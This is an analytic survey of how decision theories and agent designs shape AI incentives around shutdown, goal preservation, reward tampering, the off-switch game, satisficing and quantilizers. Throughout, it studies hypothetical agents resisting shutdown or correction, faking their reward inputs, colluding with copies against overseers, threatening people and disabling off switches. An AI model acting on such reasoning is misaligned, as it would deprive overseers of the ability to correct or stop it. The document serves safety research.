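EDT agents can also give up resources for something that looks worthless. In a problem Gallow calls "Pay for Ignorance", an agent wants only paperclips. Yesterday, an infallible predictor gave it 100 paperclips if she foresaw that it would hand over one paperclip at stage 2. At stage 1, the agent can give up 90 paperclips to avoid hearing her prediction, which she will otherwise reveal.

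An EDT agent that doesn't know the prediction hands over the single paperclip, because doing so is evidence that it gets the 100. Once it knows the prediction, handing over the paperclip provides no new evidence and only leaves it with one fewer. A sophisticated agent expects that if it hears the prediction, it will keep its paperclip and so will turn out to have received nothing. It therefore gives up 90 paperclips to avoid hearing the prediction and ends up with 9. A resolute agent hears the prediction and hands over the paperclip anyway.

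| Agent | Pays 90 at stage 1 | Pays 1 at stage 2 | Final paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated EDT | yes | yes | 9 |
| Resolute EDT | no | yes | 99 |
| CDT | no | no | 0 |

Gallow writes that the agent need not be evidentialist, and that one can construct similar problems for CDT. But in this problem a CDT agent would never hand over the single paperclip, because the predictor has already acted, so the agent has no reason to give one up to stay ignorant. It ends up with less than the EDT agent that gave away 90.

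Free information can harm a sophisticated EDT agent because the agent can't commit to ignoring what it learns. The same is true of agents that violate the independence axiom.

Evidentialists defend this kind of inconsistency by saying that the agent's situation has changed. Suppose both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent. Before looking, an EDT agent would pay to commit itself to taking one box. After looking, it takes both, because its choice is no longer evidence about what they contain. CDT agents change their minds in a similar way in the original problem once the predictor has made the forecast, because they can no longer influence it. Oesterheld and Conitzer accept both defences, but they find no such event between Monday and Tuesday in the seller's game. CDT simply treats a present choice differently from a future one there.

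That difference counts somewhat against CDT, but EDT can also lead to bad outcomes. Weatherson (2024), in *Why ain’t evidentialists rich?*, gives a sequence of choices in which EDT predictably does worse than CDT, and notes that such cases exist for almost any pair of theories. *Evidence, causality, and sequential choice* (2024) argues that, under the assumptions behind these charges of inconsistency, every theory that satisfies two attractive conditions is open to the same charge. EDT also has to specify whether an agent that acts repeatedly treats its next action or its whole policy as evidence. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, found that these are two natural ways to extend EDT to such settings, while CDT has only one.

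### A predictor that rewards compliance

The choice of decision theory can determine whether an agent accepts shutdown. Suppose its operators can predict with 90% accuracy whether it will comply with a shutdown request. If they predicted compliance, they have already set aside resources worth 100 to its goals. Resisting would gain it another 20. A CDT agent assigns probability q to the operators having set aside the resources.

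| | Comply | Resist |
|---|---|---|
| EDT | 0.9 × 100 = 90 | 0.1 × 100 + 20 = 30 |
| CDT | 100·q | 100·q + 20 |

The EDT agent complies, and would do so if the predictions were anything over 60% accurate, while the CDT agent resists however accurate they are.

The operators could fix this by making the grant after the agent complies, so that compliance causes the payment. A CDT agent that learned of the scheme before the operators made their prediction would also want to bind itself to comply. It would give up as much as 60 for this, because binding itself would raise its expected payoff from 30 to 90.

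Neal suggests another reason a CDT agent might comply. He argues that near-perfect prediction would require simulating the agent's thoughts, and that the agent couldn't then tell whether it was the original or the simulation. If it is the simulation, its choice causes the prediction, so CDT recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem. In the shutdown case, suppose the simulation is perfect and the agent assigns probability s to being the simulation. Complying gains 100·s and resisting gains 20·(1 − s), so the agent complies if s is greater than 1/6. The argument works only if a simulated agent cares about what happens outside the simulation. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) examines more generally whether changing how CDT agents reason about where they might be would lead them to the policy that looks best in advance.

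EDT is safer here because the predictor rewards compliance. The running example shows what happens with other predictors. Suppose someone has already forecast the agent's choice with 90% accuracy, and added a bonus to the agent's utility if they forecast the choice they wanted. The utilities of a, b, c and "off" are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The table gives the probability that the agent continues.

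| Size of the bonus | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDT agent | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| EDT agent, bonus for predicted stopping | 75% | 55% | 36% | 5% |
| EDT agent, bonus for predicted continuing | 75% | 90% | 97% | over 99.9% |

An EDT agent is easier to influence with rewards that somebody has already handed out. This helps operators who want the agent to stop, but it would equally help a thief or a rival AI that wanted the agent to keep running.

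### Copies that act together

Evidence can come from copies of an agent as well as from predictors. Suppose two copies of an AI, unable to communicate, must each decide whether to make a bid for resources. A copy that bids gains 100 if the other also bids and loses 30 if the other abstains. A copy that abstains gets 20 either way.

If a CDT agent thinks there is a 30% chance that the other copy will bid, it values bidding at 0.3 × 100 − 0.7 × 30 = 9, so it abstains. If an EDT agent expects the other copy to match its choice 90% of the time, it values bidding at 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 30 = 87, so it bids. This time, CDT leads to the more cautious choice.

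That caution depends on the 30% estimate. A CDT agent bids if it thinks the other copy is more than about 38% likely to bid. Two CDT agents that each expected the other to bid would both bid, and both expectations would be correct.

Correlation between copies can also restrain them. Suppose each copy can grab part of a shared resource. If neither grabs, each gets 50. If only one grabs, it gets 70 and the other gets 10. If both grab, the conflict leaves each with 30. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a CDT agent grabs because it gains 20 by grabbing, whatever the other does. An EDT agent with a 90% chance of matching its copy averages 46 by holding back and 34 by grabbing, so it holds back.

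Soares and Fallenstein consider the limiting case of a program that plays against an exact copy of itself. The two must act alike, yet standard causal reasoning leads each to defect because neither can affect the other. Soares and Fallenstein treat this as a flaw in causal reasoning, but it could be useful for safety. An overseer who asks one copy of a model to check another copy's work would not want the two to cooperate against the overseer.

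### Cooperation that leaves people out

Bostrom points out that an evidential agent might even change its final goals because of such correlations. If it believes that similar agents exist elsewhere in the universe and that its choices are evidence about theirs, it could adopt a final goal that includes their welfare, because this would be evidence that they had adopted a goal that includes its own. It could achieve the same result by keeping its old goal and acting each time as if it had the new one. Changing the goal would be an exception to the tendency of agents to protect their final goals, which Gallow found the most plausible of the convergent tendencies on Bostrom's list.

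Soares has argued that this kind of reasoning need not lead a powerful AI to spare humanity, though some people have hoped it would. An FDT agent cooperates when the other side's cooperation depends on its own, and takes what it can from anyone whose behaviour doesn't depend on its choice. In the shared-resource example, an agent holds back only if the other side has more than a 75% chance of matching its choice. Another copy could easily meet that condition. A person who can't predict the AI, and whose choice is therefore unrelated to the AI's, would match it only half the time, so the AI would do better by grabbing.

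Programs can sometimes establish such a connection by inspecting each other's source code, which people don't have. Soares and Fallenstein describe work by Bárász and colleagues on programs that act on what they can prove about an opponent from its code. Some of these programs reliably cooperate in a one-off prisoner's dilemma and cannot be exploited.

Soares's argument seems right about a superintelligence that people can't predict, but it is weaker for earlier systems. Operators who can run copies of a model and test its responses have the connection that Soares says is missing, and they can use it to reward compliance.

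### A universe in two halves

Turner describes an extreme case in *A world in which the alignment problem seems lower-stakes*. A person gives an AI its utility function, and the universe then splits into two halves that can never interact, with the person in one and the AI in the other. The AI's total utility is the sum of its utilities for each half. Nothing the AI does can change what happens in the human half, so if it follows CDT, that half only adds a constant to the expected utility of every act. Such an AI has no reason to kill people there or seek power over them, however bad its goals are.

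Turner uses the case to show that the danger of power-seeking depends on the environment as well as the agent's goals. One reader objected that the AI would still have reasons to survive, improve itself and gather resources in its own half. That is correct, but it doesn't undermine Turner's point, because these activities would no longer harm people.

The separation is less reliable under other decision theories, because the split removes every causal connection between the halves but can leave correlations in place. Turner notes that an AI might commit itself to making humans worse off, perhaps by simulating people and torturing them in its own half, unless it gets the result it wants in the human half. The threat could be worthwhile if people in the human half could predict it and would change their behaviour because of it. An evidential agent might also treat its own acts as evidence about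 similar agents in the human half.

### A theory chosen for safety

If the choice of theory affects behaviour this much, designers might choose one for its safety. In 2021, Adam Shimi and Evan Hubinger proposed LCDT, a variant of CDT in which the agent reasons as if its decisions had no effect on other agents, including people and its own future selves. It can still plan to move objects or write text. But it sees no benefit in schemes that rely on copies or successors, or in deceiving an overseer, because deception works only by changing what the overseer thinks.

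LCDT removes some useful incentives along with the harmful ones. Suppose an agent gains 20 by resisting shutdown, and its operators try to pay it 100 only if it complies, but make the wrong decision 10% of the time. An ordinary CDT agent complies, because complying is worth 90 and resisting is worth 30. An LCDT agent resists, because it treats the operators' response as unaffected by its choice and so counts only the 20. Threats of punishment wouldn't influence it either. It would have no reason to talk people out of pressing the off switch, but it might still cut the wire, because a wire isn't an agent. Designers would also need a reliable way for the system to recognise which parts of the world are agents, including other AI systems and organisations.

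### Does convergence depend on the theory?

Some readers thought Gallow's use of Newcomblike problems was a distraction. *All of J. Dmitri Gallow's Comments + Replies* partly preserves an exchange in which Jeremy Gillen argued that instrumental convergence would appear whatever decision theory an agent used, because more control over the future is valuable for most goals. He saw no need to include predictors in the model. Gallow replied that he wanted to prove results about every decision, rather than about one particular scenario.

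Gillen's claim holds wherever an act is evidence only of its own effects, which probably includes most decisions about gathering resources or improving technology. When predictors or copies are involved, the theories can differ on how much control an option provides. In the shutdown grant case, a CDT agent sees resistance as a way to gain 20 without losing anything, while an EDT agent sees it as lowering the chance of the grant from 90% to 10%.

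Even then, the tendency to avoid shutdown remains if we know nothing about the predictor. Suppose the EDT agent in the running example is equally likely to face a predictor that rewards stopping or one that rewards continuing, and knows which it faces. Averaged over the two cases, its probability of continuing is about 72% with a bonus of 0.25, 66% with a bonus of 0.5, and 53% with a bonus of 1. This average approaches one half as the bonus grows but doesn't fall below it. To push the probability below one half, operators would have to make the predictions themselves, or at least know what the agent expected other predictors to reward.

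## Agents that value a reward signal, a fixed goal or human wishes they must infer

Omohundro and Bostrom both expected capable agents to protect their goals and their own existence. Both tendencies depend on where the agent's goal comes from, and neither follows from maximising expected utility alone, whichever decision theory the agent uses. An agent might have a utility function that stays the same whatever it learns, try to collect a reward signal, or try to satisfy human wishes that it must infer from evidence.

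### Keeping or changing one's desires

Gallow tests goal preservation with an agent that can either keep its desires and then choose between two prizes, a and b, or adopt new desires that will make it choose a. If the agent cares only about which prize it gets, changing its desires can't help it. An agent with random desires has a 50% chance of preferring b, in which case it keeps its desires. Otherwise it prefers a, which it gets whether or not it changes. If it then decides by tossing a coin, its overall chance of keeping its desires is 75%.

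Gallow also lets the agent care about whether its desires have changed, so getting a with old desires and getting a with new ones are different worlds. The agent then compares the single world that follows from changing with the better of the two that can follow from keeping. If the values of these three worlds are independent draws from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be the highest, so the agent keeps its desires with probability 2/3. The probability is slightly higher if the agent can't foresee which option it will prefer after the change. For example, it is 17/24, or about 71%, if changing gives an even chance of a or b and all the values are uniform between 0 and 1.

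The same mechanism makes the agent likely to keep its current desires in the example. Suppose the agent is already running and the operators offer to rewrite its desires so that it will issue command 1. Refusing leaves three worlds open and accepting leaves one, so the agent refuses with probability 3/4.

Some goals, however, can't be pursued without being given up. Gallow describes an agent that wants only to press the left of two buttons as often as possible. Pressing it changes the agent's goal to pressing the right button, and pressing that one changes the goal back.

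### Which goal judges the future

Gallow's agent uses its current desires to judge new ones, and it correctly predicts what it would do if it adopted the new ones. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) shows that an agent has a reason to preserve its goal only if it does both.

In their model, the agent chooses at every step both an action in the world and the utility function that will guide it from the next step on. It can change that function in any way. Their example is an agent that plays chess by typing its moves into a text interface. Because of a bug, it can also type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always gives the maximum score of 1.

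Suppose good play earns an average of 0.6 per step, and a player who doesn't care about the result earns 0.1. With a discount factor of 0.9, a score of 1 at every step is worth 10 in total. The agent can make a good move and change its utility function in the same step.

| How the agent judges the future | Value of rewriting the function | Value of leaving it alone |
|---|---|---|
| By the function it will have later ("hedonistic") | 10 | 6 |
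| By its present function, assuming it will go on playing as now ("ignorant") | 6 | 6 |
| By its present function, foreseeing how it will really play ("realistic") | 1.5 | 6 |

The hedonistic agent rewrites its utility function, and Everitt and colleagues prove that no other policy could score higher by the agent's own standard. They leave open how it would behave afterwards. It might care only about surviving to keep its perfect score, which would make it hard to stop, or it might not care whether anyone switches it off.

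The ignorant agent sees no difference between the two options. It won't set out to change its goal, but it may do so by accident, or damage its own hardware, because it doesn't expect either to affect its later actions.

The realistic agent either keeps its utility function or changes it harmlessly, meaning that its later choices are as good, judged by the original function, as those it would have made without the change. Bill Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had already proved that an agent won't change its utility function if it modifies itself only for a strict gain. Everitt and colleagues dropped that condition, so their result also covers agents that break ties arbitrarily.

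Omohundro's argument therefore holds for realistic agents, so if designers specify the wrong utility function, the agent will resist their attempts to correct it. Even an agent whose utility function is designed to change as it learns about human values will have an incentive to modify itself to stop learning.

An agent that ignores the possibility that somebody will modify its actions has no such reason to resist. *How RL agents behave when their actions are modified* notes that some standard learning agents are like this, which makes them corrigible. That could be useful, but it is hard to rely on in a very capable system, which might learn how modifications affect it and start to take them into account.

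### Faking the evidence

A realistic chess agent wouldn't change its utility function, but if that function depends on the reported result of each game, the agent might still cheat by altering the program that reports the results. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) treats this as a separate problem from tampering with the reward function itself. One of its hypothetical examples is a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver, uses it to appear to have reached its destination, and stops driving.

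Much of the theory of such cases concerns Marcus Hutter's AIXI, an idealised agent that his *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) presents as part of a formal theory of intelligence. AIXI considers every computer program that could have produced its observations so far. It gives a program n bits long a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so a program ten bits shorter than another gets about a thousand times the weight. It then picks the action with the highest expected total reward. No real computer could run AIXI, but it shows what a reward-seeking agent would do if it could learn any computable environment.

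Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, gave four variants of this agent a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent rewrite its own inputs. They then made the agents mortal by letting the environment change their code.

| Agent | What it maximises | Fakes its inputs? | Behaviour when its code can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | Reward, which is part of what it observes | Yes | Acts like an agent that wants only to survive |
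| Goal-seeking | Reaching a goal defined by observations, as soon as possible | Yes | Depends on the goal; may find or create a safe place first |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its inputs | Yes | Acts much like a survival agent, but faking its inputs blinds it |
| Knowledge-seeking | What it learns about its environment | Not consistently | Tries to survive so that it can go on learning |

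The reward-seeking agent sets the box to show the maximum reward of 1. If honest work earns an average reward of r, the agent will start using the box at the latest when it puts the probability that the box exists above 1/(2 − r), which is two-thirds when r is 0.5. The goal-seeking agent may need much less evidence. Each step of delay halves the value it places on success, so if reaching the real goal takes ten steps and faking it convincingly takes three, it will use the box once it puts the chance that the box exists above 1 in 128. The prediction-seeking agent uses the box to feed itself inputs that are easy to predict. The knowledge-seeking agent learns most from inputs it doesn't expect, and it can't learn about the outside world from inputs it wrote itself.

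Ring and Orseau compare the reward-seeking agent with an agent that scores 1 whenever its code is intact and 0 otherwise. They find that the two behave identically in the special case where any change to the code turns the agent into a simple program that receives no reward. The reward-seeking agent can then get the maximum reward at every step while its code is intact, so its only remaining aim is to keep it that way. It can still watch for threats because it needs to fake only the reward, not its other observations. The goal-seeking agent has to replace its real observations, so it might first make itself safe "by hiding, by eliminating threats, or by negotiating".

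Ring and Orseau concluded that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best design for artificial general intelligence. Jan Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), points out that random noise distracts the version that seeks unpredictable inputs, because noise is always unpredictable but teaches the agent nothing. A version that seeks information about which environment it is in avoids this problem. But even a perfect knowledge-seeker could be dangerous, because its utility function gives no weight to the people its experiments might harm.

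Another remedy is to define utility on the agent's model of the world instead of its raw observations, as *Model-based Utility Functions* does. If such an agent wants diamonds, it gains nothing by faking sightings of them, because it knows that fake sightings don't add diamonds to the world. Whether an expected utility maximiser has a reason to fake its inputs therefore depends on whether its goal is to receive certain inputs.

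### When death is worth zero

AIXI has no explicit attitude to death, but it behaves as if it had one. Its probabilities for the next observation can add up to less than 1, because some of the programs it considers may never produce another observation. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) interpret the missing probability as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying, where dying means receiving no more observations and taking no more actions. They prove that such an agent values death exactly as it would value receiving zero reward for ever.

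Whether the agent avoids death then depends on the range of rewards its designers choose. Martin, Everitt and Hutter consider a version of the agent that knows its environment. If rewards can't be negative, it avoids any action that leads to certain death, provided some alternative has a positive value. If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action as soon as one is available. Subtracting the same amount from every reward normally doesn't change what an agent prefers, but here it does, because the value of death stays at zero.

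In the running example, suppose that "off" is death in this sense, and that the rewards for a, b and c are independent and uniform over a range of width 1. A very patient agent continues if at least one of these rewards is positive.

| Range of rewards | 0 to 1 | −0.5 to 0.5 | −0.8 to 0.2 | −1 to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of continuing | 100% | 87.5% | 48.8% | 0% |

The agent ranks a, b and c in the same order throughout. Designers could get the same behaviour in each case by giving "off" an explicit reward and shifting it along with the other rewards.

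Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using negative rewards as a tripwire. An agent that preferred not to exist would destroy itself once it became capable enough, instead of improving itself further. They admit that this agent would itself be a safety risk. Such an agent also wouldn't solve the shutdown problem, because it would try to cause its own shutdown.

An agent that has to learn about its environment can also come to underestimate the dangers it has survived. Suppose it starts out thinking it equally likely that every step carries a 10% risk of death and that no step carries any. If it survives 20 steps, it will put the probability of the dangerous hypothesis at only about 11%, even if that hypothesis is true. The decisive evidence for danger would be its own death, which it can never observe. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of its risk of dying on the path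 it actually takes falls towards zero, however dangerous that path is. It can still believe that some other action, such as jumping off a cliff, would kill it. An agent like this would avoid dangers it had never faced, but might take fewer and fewer precautions against those it had survived by luck.

### Is the reward the message or the point?

Designers usually intend reward to give an agent information about something else. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that an advanced agent can't tell from its observations whether it should care about that other thing or the reward itself. Suppose people send a reward whenever a room is tidy. The agent may conclude that its goal is a tidy room or that its goal is to receive the reward. Everything it has seen fits both conclusions, and no later observation can refute the second,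 so the agent has a reason to take control of the reward.

An agent might fake its reward as a test even if it doubts that the arrival of the reward is what counts. Suppose honest work earns 0.8 per step, the agent's discount factor is 0.99, and it can fake a reward of 1 for a single step. If the arrival of the reward is what counts, the agent gains 0.2 now and at every later step, for a discounted total of 20. If not, it loses 0.8 once. The test is therefore worthwhile if the agent assigns more than about a 4% chance to the first case. For a myopic agent, which considers only the current step, the threshold is 80%.

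The test appeals to the patient agent because the agent loses little by running it and can return to its usual work afterwards. If people were likely to notice and shut the agent down, it would need to be much more confident before trying the test. The argument also requires the agent to take the hypothesis about the signal seriously. If its training strongly favoured explanations in terms of tidy rooms, its confidence in that hypothesis might never reach 4%.

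Critics have focused on Cohen, Hutter and Osborne's assumption that the agent forms hypotheses about its environment, including where its rewards come from, at least as well as a person could. They object that an agent could understand this perfectly and still not want the reward, as someone playing a video game may want to win but have no interest in a high score obtained by cheating. The reply is that an agent which keeps revising its idea of success to fit the rewards it receives, and then pursues success, is optimising reward whatever its deeper motive. This is true of such an agent, but it doesn't cover one that settled on its goal earlier and now protects it, as Everitt's realistic agent would. In *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, interviewers at Hear This Idea also asked Cohen whether trained systems really optimise reward, a doubt that applies to every model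 of a reward-seeking agent.

Cohen and Hutter concluded in The Decoder that humanity probably won't survive if anyone deploys a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learning agent. Getting from input tampering to that conclusion takes several more steps. An agent that already gives itself the maximum reward can gain only by making sure the reward continues, and the value of doing so depends on the agent's patience. Suppose people have a 1-in-1,000 chance of switching it off at each step. Removing that risk doubles the expected total reward of an agent with a discount factor of 0.999, but adds less than 1% when the discount factor is 0.9. The patient agent would give up a lot of reward to make itself secure. Whether it would attack people also depends on its chance of winning and on what would happen to it if it lost.

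One way to avoid the problem is to build an agent that treats reward as evidence about what people value. Everitt and Hutter's *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes such an agent, which tries to maximise a true utility function it doesn't know. A sensor that always reports 1 would provide no information about that function, so an agent that understood this would have no reason to rig its sensor that way.

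### The off-switch game

An agent that is unsure what people want may also have a reason to let them switch it off. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) study a robot considering an action on a person's behalf. The robot can act at once, which bypasses the off switch; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or defer, by announcing the action and letting the person allow it or press the switch. Its only goal is to do what is best for the person, who knows what the action is worth to them.

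Suppose the action is equally likely to be worth +10 or −8. Acting at once is worth 1 on average. If the robot defers and the person never makes mistakes, the person allows the action when it is worth +10 and presses the switch when it is worth −8, so deferring is worth 5 on average. The robot prefers to leave the switch working because it learns from the person's decision whether the action is worth taking.

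Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to such a person is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. The advantage over the next best option is the smaller of two amounts:

- the chance that the action is good, times its average value when it is good
- the chance that it is bad, times the average harm when it is bad

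In the example these are 5 and 4, so the advantage is 4. The proof uses the same reasoning as Good's theorem that free information never lowers expected utility. The proof would fail if the switch were pressed at random, for instance by lightning, because the robot would then learn nothing from being switched off.

People do make mistakes. If the person gives the wrong answer with probability ε, deferring is worth 5 − 9ε. This is less than the value of acting at once when ε is greater than 4/9, so the robot defers to anyone who is right at least 56% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also analyse a person who is more likely to make mistakes when little is at stake. If the robot's beliefs about the action's value follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the advantage of deferring is

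σ² × S − |μ| × C

where S measures how sharply the person's chance of allowing the action rises with its value, and C is the chance that they overrule the robot's best guess. An uncertain robot therefore has more reason to defer, and a careless person gives it less. Tobias Wängberg and colleagues generalised the analysis to any beliefs and any pattern of human error in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), and found that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

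### What happens as the agent learns

The robot becomes less willing to defer as it becomes more certain. If, in the example, it assigns probability p to the action being worth +10, it defers only while the person's error rate is below 4(1 − p)/(4 + p).

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | 50% | 70% | 90% | 99% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest error rate at which it defers | 44% | 26% | 8% | 0.8% | 0% |

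Sometimes we would want a robot not to defer to people. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, where it would be irresponsible to offer the child an off switch. But a robot whose confidence is misplaced also won't defer, so the switch fails when people need it most. Suppose the robot is 99% sure that an action is good, but the action is actually worth −8. It will ignore a person who is wrong only 5% of the time and lose 8, whereas deferring would have lost 0.4 on average.

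The running example can be adapted in the same way. Suppose the agent wants whatever its operators want, and knows that its best command is worth M to them. It doesn't know what "off" is worth to them, except that every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The operators ask it to stop, and they give the wrong instruction with probability ε. The agent complies if

(1 − ε)·(1 − M)² > ε·M²

When M is 0.5, the agent obeys any operator who does better than chance. When M is 0.75, it obeys only operators who are wrong less than 10% of the time, and when M is 0.9, the limit is about 1.2%. Operators therefore have to be more reliable for the agent to obey them when it believes it can do more good.

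Designers can't solve this by making the agent as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot with more uncertainty than the evidence justifies produces less value, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

Their game also assumes that the person's decision is the robot's only source of information. They acknowledge that, with other sources available, a robot might disable its switch, learn what it needs to know, and then decide. In the example, deferring to someone who makes mistakes 10% of the time is worth 4.1. If the robot could instead disable the switch and learn the answer for certain from the person's past choices, it would expect to get 5.

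A defender could correctly reply that a robot in the game needs no off switch once it really knows what people want, because its payoff is by definition the person's payoff. But an off switch mainly protects against mistakes in the design, including a mistaken account of how human choices reveal human wishes. A robot with such a flaw could collect endless evidence and become certain of the wrong answer. It would also protect its flawed goal for the same reasons as any other realistic agent.

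The robot also defers only if asking permission doesn't lower its payoff too much. In the example, it would ask as long as the loss was less than 4, and a more confident robot would accept only a much smaller loss. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) study a version of the problem where the person communicates their preferences to the AI, and examine how the best strategies change when sending messages lowers payoffs. They confirm that the AI will leave its off switch enabled only if it is uncertain about the person's utility, and extend the analysis to people who can't compare some of their options.

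### When each side knows something different

Even an agent with exactly the right goal may avoid its off switch if it has information that the person lacks. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) describe an AI that helps someone delete files. The person knows whether their computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the AI knows whether the code it has obtained is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

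| Value of running the code | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks permission, the person learns nothing about the code from the request. Their best response is to allow it on version 2.0 and refuse on version 1.0, which gives an average value of 1. The pair do better if the AI runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The person can follow the same rule, but now refuses only when the code would crash the computer. The average value rises to 7/4, and Garber and colleagues show that no other pair of strategies does as well.

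They also prove that the AI can always defer without loss if it knows nothing relevant that the person doesn't, and that it can do equally well by never deferring if the person knows nothing relevant that it doesn't. Garber and colleagues found cases where giving the person more information, or the AI less, makes the AI defer less. Letting the two exchange a limited number of messages can also make the AI defer less, although it never makes the best achievable result worse.

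These results assume that the person is perfectly rational, that asking is free, and that the person and the AI have exactly the same goal. Under those assumptions, the person benefits from letting the AI sometimes act without permission, because their average payoff is 7/4 instead of 1. But they can't tell from the AI's behaviour whether the assumptions hold. An AI that bypasses the switch because it has more information looks the same as one that bypasses it because it has a different goal. Operators who are unsure about the AI's goal may therefore prefer one that always asks, even though their average payoff is lower, because they can then stop it.

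## Agents that do not maximise

The agents discussed so far choose the best option they can find, by one standard or another. But real systems often accept the first adequate plan, compare only a few plans, or repeat whatever worked during training. If the arguments for AI risk depended on perfect optimisation, developers could avoid the risks they describe by building agents that optimise less.

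### Settling for good enough

A satisficer, a concept from the economist Herbert Simon, accepts any option that reaches a set threshold. Suppose the agent in the running example chooses with equal probability among the final states that reach its threshold, or among all four if none does. It still continues with probability 3/4, whatever the threshold. The rule treats the four states alike and their utilities come from the same distribution, so the agent is equally likely to pick any of them. The same holds for an agent that seeks the worst state and for one that picks a final state at random.

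An agent that tosses a coin at step 1 also acts at random, but it continues only half the time. Turner and Tadepalli, in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), compare this kind of difference to the difference between turning a steering wheel at random and driving to a random destination.

The tendency is weaker if the satisficer applies its threshold to first steps. Suppose utilities are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and the agent accepts any first step from which it could reach a state worth at least 0.9. Continuing passes this test with probability 1 − 0.9³, or 27.1%, and stopping passes with probability 10%. If both pass or neither does, the agent tosses a coin. This gives

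probability of continuing = 1/2 + (0.271 − 0.1)/2 ≈ 0.59

The figure peaks at about 69%, when the threshold is near 0.58. Both steps usually pass when the threshold is very low and fail when it is very high, so in either case the agent usually picks between them at random with equal odds. This kind of satisficing makes the agent less predictable, but no threshold makes it favour stopping.

### Retargetable decision rules

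Turner and Tadepalli found a general condition behind these results. Their decision rules take in a parameter θ, such as a utility function, and give the probability that the agent chooses from one set of options or another. Let A be the options that involve shutdown and B the options that involve staying on. The rule is n-retargetable from A to B if, for every θ that makes it favour A:

- there are n ways to rearrange θ that make the rule favour B
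- each rearranged parameter is one that the rule allows
- different rearrangements never produce the same parameter, even from different starting points.

The theorem states that if a rule is n-retargetable, at least n times as many rearrangements of any θ favour B as favour A. The proof extends the counting argument behind the 2021 theorems by matching every parameter that favours A with n partners of its own that favour B.

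In their Pac-Man example, the player can die at once or survive to eat a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to these three endings. A maximiser and a minimiser each survive in four of the six cases. An agent that only gives better endings a higher probability is more likely to survive than die in the same four cases as the maximiser. A satisficer with a threshold of 3 is certain to survive in two cases and has an even chance of surviving in the other four.

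The theorem does not count such ties, so the first-step satisficer can meet its requirement and still continue only 59% of the time. In the running example, continuing is the only option that passes the test in 24.4% of cases, and stopping is the only one that passes in 7.3%. The ratio is more than three to one, as the theorem requires, but the agent tosses a coin in the remaining 68% of cases.

Turner and Tadepalli prove that the result holds for any rule that depends only on the expected utilities of the available lotteries, provided that B contains n relabelled copies of A. One such rule is to draw a few lotteries at random and take the best. This extends the 2021 theorems about optimal policies, and it means that imperfect optimisation alone can't be relied on to make an agent safe.

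The theorem does not cover all rules. A rule that always picks the same option has no parameter that could redirect it. Other rules are retargetable over actions instead of outcomes, which can remove the tendency to survive. Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player starts on a platform and can climb down a ladder or take one of four other actions. If those four were fatal, an agent that chose its first action by a reward attached to the action itself would tend to pick one of them and die.

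A learning algorithm may also be too weak to be retargetable. The early deep-learning algorithm DQN never learned to leave the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, so no choice of rewards for collecting items would have made it leave. Turner and Tadepalli also consider an algorithm that can explore three more rooms, so it can reach a sword as well as the key in the first room. If this algorithm stays in the first room, the key must carry a higher reward than the sword, so swapping the two rewards makes it leave. They argue semi-formally, without training any agents, and speculate that better algorithms will generally be more retargetable. On this view, the reinforcement learning agents of 2022 were safe because they couldn't learn the complex sequences of actions needed to resist shutdown.

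Useful systems plausibly must be retargetable, since people want to direct them to many different tasks. But a system's response to shutdown requests can stay fixed even when its tasks change. An agent that always stopped on request, and otherwise issued the command it ranked highest, would be just as useful as one without the shutdown rule whenever nobody asked it to stop. The theorem doesn't rule out such an agent, but it implies that designers can't get one from a rule that depends only on the expected utilities of final states.

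### Choosing from the better ordinary plans

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed another rule in 2015. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes an agent called a quantilizer, which starts from a base distribution over actions, such as how likely a person is to take each one. It ranks the actions by expected utility and picks at random from the best fraction q of the distribution. It imitates the base distribution when q is 1, and tends towards choosing the best action in that distribution as q approaches 0.

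If the base gives equal probability to all six plans in the running example, a quantilizer with random goals behaves as follows:

| Fraction q | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of continuing | 75% | 62.5% | 50% | 43.75% | 50% |

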